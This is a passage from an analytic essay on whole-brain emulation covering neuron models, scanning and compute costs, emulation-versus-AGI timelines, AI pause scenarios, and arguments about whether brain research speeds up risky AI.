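The most useful recordings come from animals whose brains researchers then scan, because the two kinds of data together let them test whether a neuron's structure predicts its activity. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it performed tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The team was still proofreading the connectome when Schons wrote his essay, and he expected the full version in 2026.

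Microscopes can't record activity throughout a mammal's brain because light scatters in tissue, which limits them to picking out single neurons in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest mouse recordings measure about a million neurons near the surface, each twice a second. Schons calculates that recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, about 7,000 times as many as those recordings. A human brain would need 17.2 trillion a second, more than eight million times as many as the mouse recordings. Electrodes can go deeper, but each one damages tissue on the way in. During brain surgery, researchers have used temporary probes to record up to about 100 human neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

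Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain is permanently out of reach. Ruling it out permanently is a strong claim, and for mice they allow a speculative exception for "neural dust", tiny wireless sensors scattered through the tissue. But no existing method comes close to recording every neuron, and a plan for human emulation can't sensibly count on one that will.

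### What wiring leaves open

The type of model neuron in Shiu's fly, called leaky integrate-and-fire, shows why a connectome isn't enough. The voltage V across the cell's membrane follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

Here I(t) is the current arriving through the cell's synapses, and R is the cell's electrical resistance. V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to when no current arrives, and τ sets how quickly it returns. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires a spike and its voltage resets.

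Suppose a neuron rests at −65 millivolts, has a threshold of −50, and has a resistance of 100 megaohms. A steady current of 0.1 nanoamps raises its voltage by 10 millivolts, to −55, so the neuron never fires. Doubling the current would be enough to raise the voltage to −45, which is above the threshold. If the membrane time constant τ is 20 milliseconds and the voltage resets to −65 after each spike, the neuron then fires about 36 times a second.

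A connectome shows which neurons contribute to I, and the size of a synapse gives some idea of its strength. The connectome does not give the resistance, the threshold or τ. A neuron with identical wiring but a threshold of −57 millivolts would fire at the weaker current, while the original would not. These properties depend on the cell's ion channels and other molecules, which an ordinary electron microscope scan mostly misses.

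Recording the neuron's voltage helps, but it may not be enough to determine the neuron's settings. The resistance R and the current I appear in the equation only as a product, so strong synapses on a cell with low resistance can produce exactly the same voltage as weak synapses on a cell with high resistance. The difference would matter once the neuron gained a new synapse, because the same added current would change the voltage more in the cell with high resistance. In a whole network, a great many combinations of settings can fit the same recordings.

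Researchers can narrow these down by interfering with the cell. If they inject a known current and measure the change in voltage, they get the resistance directly. The most precise way to do this is patch clamping, in which they seal a fine glass pipette onto a single neuron, but it is far too laborious for a whole brain. They can cover more cells by switching some neurons on with light while recording others. A fly has almost 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. If neurons with no synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, researchers would need to test only about two million pairs.

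Even two million experiments would be a lot for a fly, and nothing similar is possible in a living person. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the relationship between structure and behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using it to fill in what they can't record in larger ones. MICrONS, a large research project, provides some of this data for a mouse. It recorded about 75,000 neurons in the animal's visual cortex, then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue.

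The idea is reasonable, because a neuron's behaviour does depend on physical parts that a good enough scan could show. LICONN's developers have already trained software to predict where certain synaptic proteins are from the shape of the tissue alone. But predicting where a protein is falls well short of predicting how a cell will behave. A relationship that holds in fish might also fail in people, and nobody would have a full human recording to check it against. Researchers could partly check it by patch clamping neurons in living slices of human brain left over from surgery. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and suggests a series of increasingly large studies that would probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

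### Learning the update rules

A frozen brain model, which cannot learn, is much easier to build because each synapse needs only a fixed strength. Researchers can also test it against a few seconds of recorded activity. In a model that learns, activity changes the synapses, which changes later activity, so a small error in the learning rules can grow over days.

Some rules are fairly well known. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. For a gap of Δt between the spikes, a common version of the rule is

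change in strength = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first, and −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ₋) if it fires second

A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the change shrinks as the gap between spikes grows. If τ₊ and τ₋ are both 20 milliseconds, spikes 10 milliseconds apart produce about 61% of the largest change, and spikes 100 milliseconds apart produce less than 1%.

Researchers worked out the rules for how spike timing changes synapses largely by stimulating cells with regular, artificial patterns, so the rules may not hold for natural activity. They also describe only part of how the brain learns. Synapses can change within minutes, but over days or weeks neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. Sleep, stress and hormones affect learning too, and an equation that contains only spike times can't represent them.

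A scan can't reveal these rules directly because it destroys the brain and captures a single moment. A photograph of a chess game likewise shows where the pieces stand but not how they are allowed to move. With thousands of photographs from different games, someone could work out many of the rules, and scans of many trained and untrained animals might help in a similar way. But brains differ for many reasons besides training, and every scan is expensive.

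It would be better to measure the same kind of neuron before and after a known experience. Researchers could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and chemically preserve them at different times to see how their molecules and synapses had changed. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take. At $50 each, a million would cost $50 million, which is cheap compared with a human scan, but a hundred million would cost $5 billion. Neurons in a dish also take months to mature and lack a brain's normal inputs.

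Living animals would provide more natural data. One team recorded a small number of fly neurons for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week, collecting more than 15 hours of activity. Researchers could record neurons this way while a fly learned something, then scan its brain. They could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rules from their chemistry, but simulating even a few minutes of one synapse's activity would take vast amounts of computing.

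Researchers should not have to start again for each person they emulate. Cells of the same type probably share most of their update rules, and much of what distinguishes one person's memories from another's is probably in the wiring. But the rules have to be quite accurate. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines can impair someone's ability to form new memories while leaving them able to hold a conversation. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise seem fine for an hour but be badly impaired over a month.

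### Running the model

The leaky integrate-and-fire equation takes only a few operations to update, but a model may need 10,000 updates for each second of brain time. Schons puts a fairly simple neuron at 1 to 10 million operations a second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory, including its synapses. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments with their own voltages and add equations for ion channels. For mouse neurons modeled as single points or with five compartments, Zanichelli and colleagues give ranges of 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory.

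Emulating the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, at 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Schons estimates 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10 billion billion operations a second. Estimates of computation vary more than estimates of memory. Schons's computation figure for a mouse brain is 50 to 100 times Zanichelli and colleagues' figure, even though he led the same project. This is most likely because the lower figure includes only computation for the neurons, while the higher one also includes computation for every synapse.

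The table below estimates what it takes to emulate a human brain with 170 trillion synapses. It assumes that each synapse takes up 16 bytes and needs eight operations per update, and that the average neuron fires once a second. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), each with 80 gigabytes of memory, needed to run the emulation in real time.

| Task | Requirement | GPUs |
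|---|---|---|
| Storing every synapse | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Arithmetic, updating every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second | 200,000 |
| Reading every synapse from memory at every step | 27 billion gigabytes a second | 9 million |
| Arithmetic, updating synapses only when a spike arrives | About 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second | 5,000 |

A simple program that updates everything at every step would leave the chips waiting for data nearly all the time, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so a better program would leave each one alone until a spike arrived and then calculate what had happened to it in the meantime. This would remove most of the arithmetic and most of the reading from memory, but the computer would still have to store every synapse.

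Storage therefore determines the number of chips. Holding one petabyte takes about 12,500 H100s and holding three takes about 37,500, hence the estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs. Schons estimates 20,000. Storing numbers less precisely or leaving out very weak synapses would lower the total, but the extra information that learning requires could double the memory for each synapse. Newer chips have 288 gigabytes each, so about 10,400 of them could hold three petabytes.

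The chips also have to send each other spikes. Schons says the Fudan simulation ran so slowly mainly because its GPUs had to wait for messages from one another. The severity of this problem for a real human brain would depend on the brain's wiring. If most connections are local, engineers can keep connected neurons on the same chip, but they would need a connectome to plan this properly.

All these figures assume that fairly simple neuron models are good enough. Schons notes that detailed models often have millions of parameters for each neuron. At a million four-byte parameters per neuron, a human brain would need 344 petabytes of memory, or more than four million H100s. So the hardware looks manageable only if the brain's finer details don't matter much.

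### The cost of a first human brain

Published estimates and simple extrapolations for a human brain differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Light microscopes for a one-year scan | $2.8–4 billion | 16,000 microscopes at ExA-SPIM's price, with LICONN's sharpness |
| Electron microscope imaging | $480–720 billion | 2,400 times a 2023 estimate for a mouse |
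| First human connectome, according to Schons | About $100 billion | 1,000 times a mouse, with proofreading almost fully automated |
| First human emulation, according to Schons | Tens of billions | Success with smaller brains first; could easily be ten times higher |
| Human emulation, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report summary | $10 billion or more | An international coalition of governments, charities and companies |

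The lowest figure covers only the microscopes, at $175,000 to $250,000 each, and leaves out staff, chemicals, buildings and computing. Storage could cost as much again. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression so far shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times, which would leave about 16 to 22 million terabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 a terabyte each month, storing the compressed images for a year would cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

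Proofreading affects the cost even more. The 2023 mouse estimate, from a Wellcome Trust report, put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion. The 80-fold reduction in proofreading claimed for PATHFINDER would lower the proofreading cost to roughly $90 million to $260 million. Scaling that up 2,400 times for a human brain still gives $210 billion to $630 billion. Schons's $100 billion figure therefore depends on much better automation than PATHFINDER's, as well as cheaper imaging than is now possible with electron microscopes.

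Schons expects a whole human emulation to cost less than his figure for the connectome alone. The connectome figure uses today's prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation figure is an optimistic guess about a project decades away, so he must expect prices to fall a lot by then. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, using data pooled from many brains. Emulating a particular person would require a complete and accurate scan of that person's brain, because gaps could not be filled with data from other people's brains.

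Emulating a smaller brain would cost much less. The State of Brain Emulation Report summary puts the cost for an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a small fish, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion, again with a possible tenfold error. A fly or fish project would show which molecules a scan has to capture and how detailed each model neuron has to be, the two unknowns that could most easily multiply the cost of a human emulation.

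## Whether emulation could arrive before advanced AI

The best-informed optimistic estimate for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s. The head of one leading AI company expects AI as capable as all humans by about the start of 2028, while the middle estimate in a large survey of AI researchers is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Emulation has almost no chance of coming first if the company head is right, and some chance, though probably not a good one, if the survey is right.

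### Dates for a human emulation

Schons thinks researchers could have an accurate, well-tested emulation of a fly or fish brain by roughly 2029 to 2034. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic, and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. His range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s almost to 2100, and it covers only a generic emulation.

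An Allen Institute article also estimates three to eight years for flies and fish, and a few decades for humans. These estimates are hardly independent, because the article is about the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's researchers helped write.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts about computers that might have experiences, is no more hopeful. The experts expected emulation to arrive in the distant future, after AGI, or both, if at all. One pointed to the field's record, particularly part of the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and, in that expert's view, failed to meet its ambitious goals.

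### Where the 2064 figure comes from

Writers often quote a 50% chance of human whole-brain emulation by 2064. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap is the obvious place to look for the source of this estimate.

For the roadmap's forecast, Sandberg and Bostrom extended past trends in computing to estimate when a project could afford enough computing power to run a brain in real time. If the project had a budget of $1 billion and modeled the electrical activity of each neuron in detail, their tables imply a date of 2022 on the faster trend and 2049 on the slower one. They drew the rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if that level of detail is enough.

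The 2064 figure comes from a later working paper. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, wrote a program that invented 100,000 possible futures. In each one it picked at random how much detail an emulation needs, how much money a project has for computing (from $1 million to $1 billion), and how fast computers improve. It also picked a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready:

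arrival date = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Of the futures in which emulation arrived, half had it before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and only 2.4% before 2040. People who quote the 2064 median tend to leave out that it covers only those futures. In 20% of all the futures, computers never became good enough, so only about 40% had an emulation by 2064. Even this lower figure depends on neuroscientists eventually being able to turn a scan into a working model.

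The predicted date also depends heavily on how computers improve. With an older set of price data, the median was 2059, but emulation never arrived in 51% of the futures. With a steady exponential trend, which fitted the recent speed-up in computing poorly, the median was 2115. Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt" because the inputs were largely his own guesses.

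Twelve years later, some of those guesses need changing. Some changes point to an earlier date and others to a later one. Hardware was the last thing to arrive in 56% of his futures, but it now looks like less of a problem. Renting 20,000 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million, well within his range, and that much computing might be enough if simple neuron models will do. About 40% of his futures had serious work on whole-brain scanning under way by 2026, but the large American programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The 2064 figure is still reasonable, though only as a rough guess.

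### Dates for AGI

Forecasts for AI also vary widely, partly because forecasters mean different things by AGI. At the early end, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, according to Fortune (2026). He has an obvious stake in the subject, though Fortune notes that he has been largely right about when certain abilities would arrive.

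Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models did most of the drafting for this RAND report, and people checked the result. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly put AGI's arrival in the 2030s. In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

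| Forecast | What arrives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI as capable as all humans | By early 2028 |
| Markets and computing models | AGI, under various definitions | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | Human emulation | 2064 (median, if ever) |

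If Amodei is right, AGI will probably arrive before anyone has emulated even a fly's brain. If AGI arrives in the 2030s instead, it will still probably come before human brain emulation, which hardly any of Sandberg's scenarios achieved by then.

The 2023 survey does not settle whether emulation or advanced AI will come first. Its median date for advanced AI is 2047, close to Schons's optimistic date for emulation, and a median leaves an even chance that AI will arrive later or never. But under Sandberg's model, emulation has less than a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. So even people who expect slow progress in AI should probably think AI is more likely to come first, though with less confidence.

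A survey from before the recent excitement about AI, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also gave earlier dates for advanced AI than Sandberg's for emulation. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 onwards, and their median for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. The hundred most-cited AI authors said 2050.

The answer also depends on how advanced AI is defined. The same researchers who gave 2047 for machines that can do every task gave 2116 for the full automation of human labour. An emulation could therefore arrive after AI that does most jobs but before AI that has replaced people in all of them. It would be first only by the second definition, and AI would already have changed the world a great deal.

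### AI-scale money

The best reason to doubt these emulation dates is that hardly anyone funds the work. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than a human emulation would require even if it cost $50 billion.

More funding would speed up this work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. If a government started a crash programme in 2027, researchers might have a fly emulation by 2030 and a mouse map by 2032. If it then took one year to build and test a mouse emulation and another to scan a human brain, a human emulation could arrive in about 2034 at the earliest.

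On that schedule, emulation would arrive well before the survey's 2047 date for AI, but about six years after the date Amodei forecasts. Meeting the schedule would require almost everything to work the first time, including methods for inferring how neurons behave that nobody has yet shown to work.

The 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation, which relied heavily on Claude, argues that the field is too small to absorb so much money quickly. New researchers need training, and new laboratories take years to build. It predicts that the money would have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. The objection is plausible for the next few years but much weaker if AGI is twenty years away. Brain research might also speed up AI, which would cancel some of the benefit.

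### Help from AI

AI is already speeding up some of the work, especially tracing neurons through images, and the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* thought it could make emulation arrive sooner. But Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project. The project has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, where the chemistry limits the speed.

The calculation for faster links to computers applies here too. If half of a 20-year programme is spent waiting for cells and chemicals, the programme would still take ten years even if thinking were infinitely fast.

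AI that could compress decades of neuroscience into a few years would already be at or near AGI. Help from AI can therefore bring emulation much closer, but advanced AI would still come first. The help would mainly shorten the gap between the two.

### The gap after AGI

The 2026 memo estimates that gap by assuming that AI does all the thinking, such as designing experiments, tracing neurons and writing software. The remaining work is physical, and most of it has to be done in sequence.

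| Step | Time | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons grown in a dish takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning takes weeks, and a failed test means another round |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Technicians must preserve, stain and image the tissue |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as its very optimistic case and says that more than a year is realistic.

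A human brain would make about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. By the memo's rough figures, each block takes four or five days to prepare for an expansion microscope, nearly all of it waiting. With enough machines, a laboratory could shorten the total time by processing thousands of blocks at once, but it couldn't prepare any single block faster.

The estimate probably allows too little time for at least one step, the scan. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 fast microscopes, so a scan in two to four months would need 48,000 to 96,000. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost between $8 billion and $24 billion. According to the memo, the world currently produces a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Factories could make the microscopes while researchers worked on the update rules, but someone would have to order them before knowing whether the method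 worked.

Testing could also take longer than the memo allows. Some faults appear only after weeks of learning, and a mouse can't report a change in its personality or the loss of an old memory. A careful team would probably want to test the method on monkeys before killing a volunteer to scan their brain.

The memo also measures its one-year lag from AGI, but it assumes that superintelligent AI does the work. Systems only as good as human scientists would be a huge help, especially in large numbers, but they might take years to solve problems that the memo treats as already solved. The one year is therefore better read as a lag after superintelligence.

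A superintelligence might instead find a quicker method that nobody has thought of. According to the memo, this is doubtful because the scan has to collect petabytes of detail from throughout the brain, and no known signal could carry that much out of living tissue without damaging it. This is a decent argument against a quick scan of a living person, but it is less convincing as a limit on how quickly a superintelligence could process dead tissue. A quicker method would shorten the gap, but emulation would still arrive after advanced AI.

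### Pausing AI so that emulation can catch up

If advanced AI would otherwise arrive before emulation, emulation can come first only if AI development stops or slows down. The memo considers a worldwide pause that begins once AI is capable enough to help build emulations, and evaluates how much it would help to spend money on emulation now so that the work takes less time during the pause.

Suppose that emulation takes T months, and that a pause still in force has the same chance, h, of collapsing in each month. The probability that it lasts long enough is e^(−hT). If earlier spending saves a small amount of time, Δ months, the probability of success rises by about

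gain = hΔ e^(−hT)

The gain is small if h is very low, because the pause would probably have lasted anyway, and if h is very high, because the pause would collapse long before the emulation was ready. It is largest when the average pause lasts as long as the work (h = 1/T). The gain is then Δ/(eT), or about 0.37Δ/T.

The memo uses 12 months for T and 0.3 months, or about nine days, for Δ. The greatest possible gain is therefore 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points.

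| Average length of pause | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 2 years | 61% | 0.8 points |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2 points |

The memo's mathematics is right, but its pessimism depends almost entirely on the nine-day estimate. That estimate rests on a guess about how much time the whole field could save before AGI. A donor of $100 million then gets a share of that time in proportion to the money. With AGI ten years away, for example, the memo assumes that the field would spend $600 million and save two months, and credits the donor with 15% of the time saved. But if one well-chosen project cut the work from 12 months to six, the chance of success under a pause averaging a year would rise from 37% to 61%. Nobody knows whether such a project exists, and the formula can't be used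 to find out.

The memo then lowers the gain to 0.3 percentage points, because the pause is unlikely to have the ideal length. Its other guesses are a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety, a 10% chance of a suitable pause if they were, and a 10-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe if they arrived in time. Multiplying all four figures implies that the $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.0003 percentage points, or about one chance in 330,000. Each guess could easily be several times too high or too low, so the result is only a reason to be sceptical of spending on emulation for this purpose.

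The assumption of a constant chance of collapse is also questionable. A treaty might be fragile in its first months and then grow stronger as countries learned to check on one another. Or it might have a fixed end date, in which case finishing nine days earlier would matter only if the work would otherwise have missed that date.

A pause that began now would have to last far longer, because today's AI can't do the research for us. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He said that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants the time for safety research and testing, not for emulation, and he isn't asking for a complete halt.

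Schons's optimistic date is more than 20 years away. If a pause lasted two years on average, with a constant chance of collapse, its probability of lasting 20 years would be e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan, in which the United States, China and other powers would agree on a verifiable slowdown that spreads the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. The crash schedule to 2034 might just fit within that time, but only if a large emulation programme ran alongside the slowdown.

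Companies have offered much less. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI laws in November. It also contains a promise that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström (2026) draws attention to this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks.

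An extra year or two could be long enough for emulation only if it came after AI could do most of the research, when the memo's 7 to 20 months would apply. But Amodei wants that time before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A later pause would mean relying on very powerful AI to build the emulations while trusting everyone not to improve that AI or use it for anything more dangerous.

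## What AI could take from brain research before any emulation works

Research on emulation would produce knowledge about the brain long before it produced an emulation, and AI developers could use that knowledge immediately. Nick Bostrom saw this as a serious objection to pushing emulation forward. Other researchers see an opportunity, because the same knowledge might explain where human values come from, and AI systems might learn more about what people want from recordings of their brain activity than from their words.

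### Bostrom's spillover argument

Bostrom sets out the objection in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. It has four premises:

1. Funding for emulation speeds up neuroscience.
2. Neuroscientists will find out how parts of the brain learn and think well before they can copy a whole brain.
3. AI developers will use those findings to build brain-like AI before anyone finishes an emulation.
4. Brain-like AI is more dangerous than an emulation, and probably more dangerous than AI built from scratch.

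If all four hold, someone who funds emulation because it seems safe may instead hasten the most dangerous kind of AI. Useful findings could plausibly come before a working emulation, just as engineers learned enough about wings to build aeroplanes though they still can't copy a bird.

The claim about danger is less secure. Eth (2017) reports Bostrom's view that the brain-like route is the least safe of the three routes to AGI, partly because its products would be messier than AI built from scratch. They could also have the brain's ability to learn without whatever makes people care about each other. But AI built from scratch has become messy too, since engineers don't choose the billions of weights in a language model and understand little of what they do. Brain-like AI could still be worse, but the gap looks smaller than it did in 2014.

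*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, restates the argument in stronger terms. It calls the half-finished products "partial brain emulations", a term that covers even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. According to the essay, solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, and only near-complete success would help. A project is far more likely to stop within that range than to get past it.

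The essay considers three ways an emulation project might keep AI developers from using its findings. It could work in secret, but it would need many specialists for many years, and some would leave and take their knowledge with them. It could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but others could use the same tools to copy a piece of cortex. Or it could leave out the update rules. The resulting frozen model would reveal little, but the essay estimates that an emulated person who stays accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as the language models that already exist.

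Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make the problem worse. Training a model to be useful is easier than training it to be human in the right way, so each gap filled this way would tend to make the system more capable but less human.

One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objected that a leak would hardly matter, because AI companies are improving their models quickly without help from brains. The answer was that the usual plan for emulation needs the emulated person to do something AI can't, such as safely making themselves more intelligent. If so, the project must at some point put that ability into a computer, where other people could take it. This is a good answer to people who hope emulations will outthink AI, but a weaker one to people who want emulations only for their trustworthy judgement.

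The same commenter doubted that a scanned brain would reveal any general principles, since researchers can inspect every number inside an AI model and still struggle to explain it. That is true, but a developer might not need an explanation. The case for emulation assumes that someone can run a brain without understanding it. If that works for a human brain, it may also work for an enlarged and retrained piece of mouse cortex.

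Flourish, a company that wants to build AI on principles taken from the brain, has reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). It is reportedly valued at $2.5 billion (Slashdot, quoting Wired, *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*). Flourish hopes to make AI that learns continuously and uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that language models need. Its budget is several times what anyone spends on emulation in a year.

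Spillover from emulation research could do the most harm in the same futures where emulation has the best chance of helping. If AI built from scratch reaches AGI within a few years, both the early findings of an emulation programme and the emulation itself will come too late to matter. If AI progress stalls for decades, emulation has time to arrive first, but an idea from the brain that AI developers were missing would then help them a great deal.

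### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

The neural network came from brain science. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt built on the idea with the perceptron, a network that could learn.

Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, are the other clear case of AI borrowing from brain research. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one small part of the scene, and further cells that combine such responses. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a computer model in 1980, and Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained similar networks at the end of that decade. But the engineers departed from biology by applying exactly the same weights to every part of an image, since the brain has no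 known way of keeping distant synapses identical.

Other central ideas in AI draw very little on brain research. Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all modern networks, uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. Neuroscientists still argue about whether the brain does anything comparable. Engineers designed the transformer, which underlies today's language models, for a translation system that could process a whole sentence in parallel. Its "attention" mechanism has little in common with human attention besides the name.

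AI research has also helped to explain the brain. In 1988, Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a method that drew on mathematics and the psychology of animal learning. A program using it learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. Nearly a decade later, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal something very similar to these changes. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the coming progress in mapping and modelling neural circuits.

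The 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much they owe to neuroscience. It finds a strong influence on two, the neural network and the convolutional network, a weak influence on five, and none on 13. Both strong cases predate 1990. A different list would give different numbers, but it would be hard to compile one for the past ten years that showed a large influence from neuroscience.

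This record is only mildly reassuring. According to the 2026 essay, AI developers have had little to take from neuroscience because the field is hard and hasn't got very far. A successful emulation programme would, by design, give them more to take.

### The one-day estimate

The memo uses the record to estimate how much $100 million of emulation funding would hasten AGI. Its formula multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the size of the investment relative to a year's spending on relevant neuroscience:

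acceleration in years = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (investment ÷ annual spending)

The central guesses are 3% for neuroscience's share and 7% for the investment, which assumes annual spending of around $1.5 billion. That gives 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. The low and high guesses give about 0.2 and 4 days. The time until AGI does not affect the result, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more progress to contribute to but also makes $100 million a smaller part of total spending.

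The memo also considers a sudden breakthrough. If neuroscience has a 20% chance each decade of supplying a missing idea worth five years of AI progress, the average gain is one year per decade, or 10%. Using 10% instead of 3% raises the estimate to about two and a half days.

The analysis so far treats emulation funding as equivalent to average neuroscience funding. Bostrom argues that emulation funding would help AI developers more, because emulation researchers have to work out how the brain learns and implement it on a computer. Suppose the breakthrough would bring AGI five years sooner, and $100 million raised its chance by one percentage point. That funding would then bring AGI 18 days sooner on average.

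The effect on AI timelines also depends on the programme's size. A human emulation might cost $10 billion, a hundred times as much, and the memo's central figures would then imply an effect of about 11 weeks. The formula was not built for sums larger than the field's whole budget, so this estimate is rough. A government planning a crash programme would still need to consider the effect, though a donor with a few million dollars can reasonably ignore it.

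### Byrnes's case for connectomics

Mapping the brain's wiring may be a much safer investment than emulation research in general. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes this case in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023).

In his theory, the cortex and several other large regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, supply innate drives such as hunger, fear and, he believes, the social instincts behind compassion. In AI terms, the cortex learns how to get rewards, and the deep regions determine what counts as a reward.

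Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the brain's drives before its learning algorithm, with as long a gap as possible between the two. If the order were reversed, engineers would have a powerful learning system without knowing how to make it kind. He thinks neuroscience is heading that way, because nearly all the researchers who are talented at algorithms study the cortex and the regions that work with it.

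Connectomics would reveal more that is new about the brain's deep regions than about the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, just as a trained network's weights record the result of training and reveal little about the method that produced them. Thousands of studies have also described the cortex's structure in detail, so another map would add little. The deep regions contain many small circuits, each with its own job, and researchers have examined very few of them. In a 2026 comment, Byrnes estimated that there are a few thousand relevant cell groups and said that researchers characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

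In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping the brain structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, which the cubic millimetres of cortex mapped so far leave out. They hope these maps would help engineers design better reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour during training. Current training relies heavily on people giving answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shapes what a model does but may not affect its internal drives.

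Byrnes acknowledges that a wiring map doesn't show which cells are responsible for compassion, so people would still need theories and follow-up experiments. Human social drives may also differ from those of chimpanzees, let alone mice, which would make human data important. In 2023 he thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s. By 2026 he was talking about a bare-bones one in 2040 or 2050.

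Byrnes partly agrees with the essay against emulation research. He said that if someone announced an emulation project and gave no details, he would guess that it was harmful. He disagrees with the essay about connectomics because he disagrees with its strategy. The essay gives priority to delaying AGI, while Byrnes will accept a small risk of hastening it in exchange for a good chance of learning something about alignment. The reply to him was that research that stays safe by avoiding how intelligence works probably can't explain how a mind's values hold up as it becomes more intelligent.

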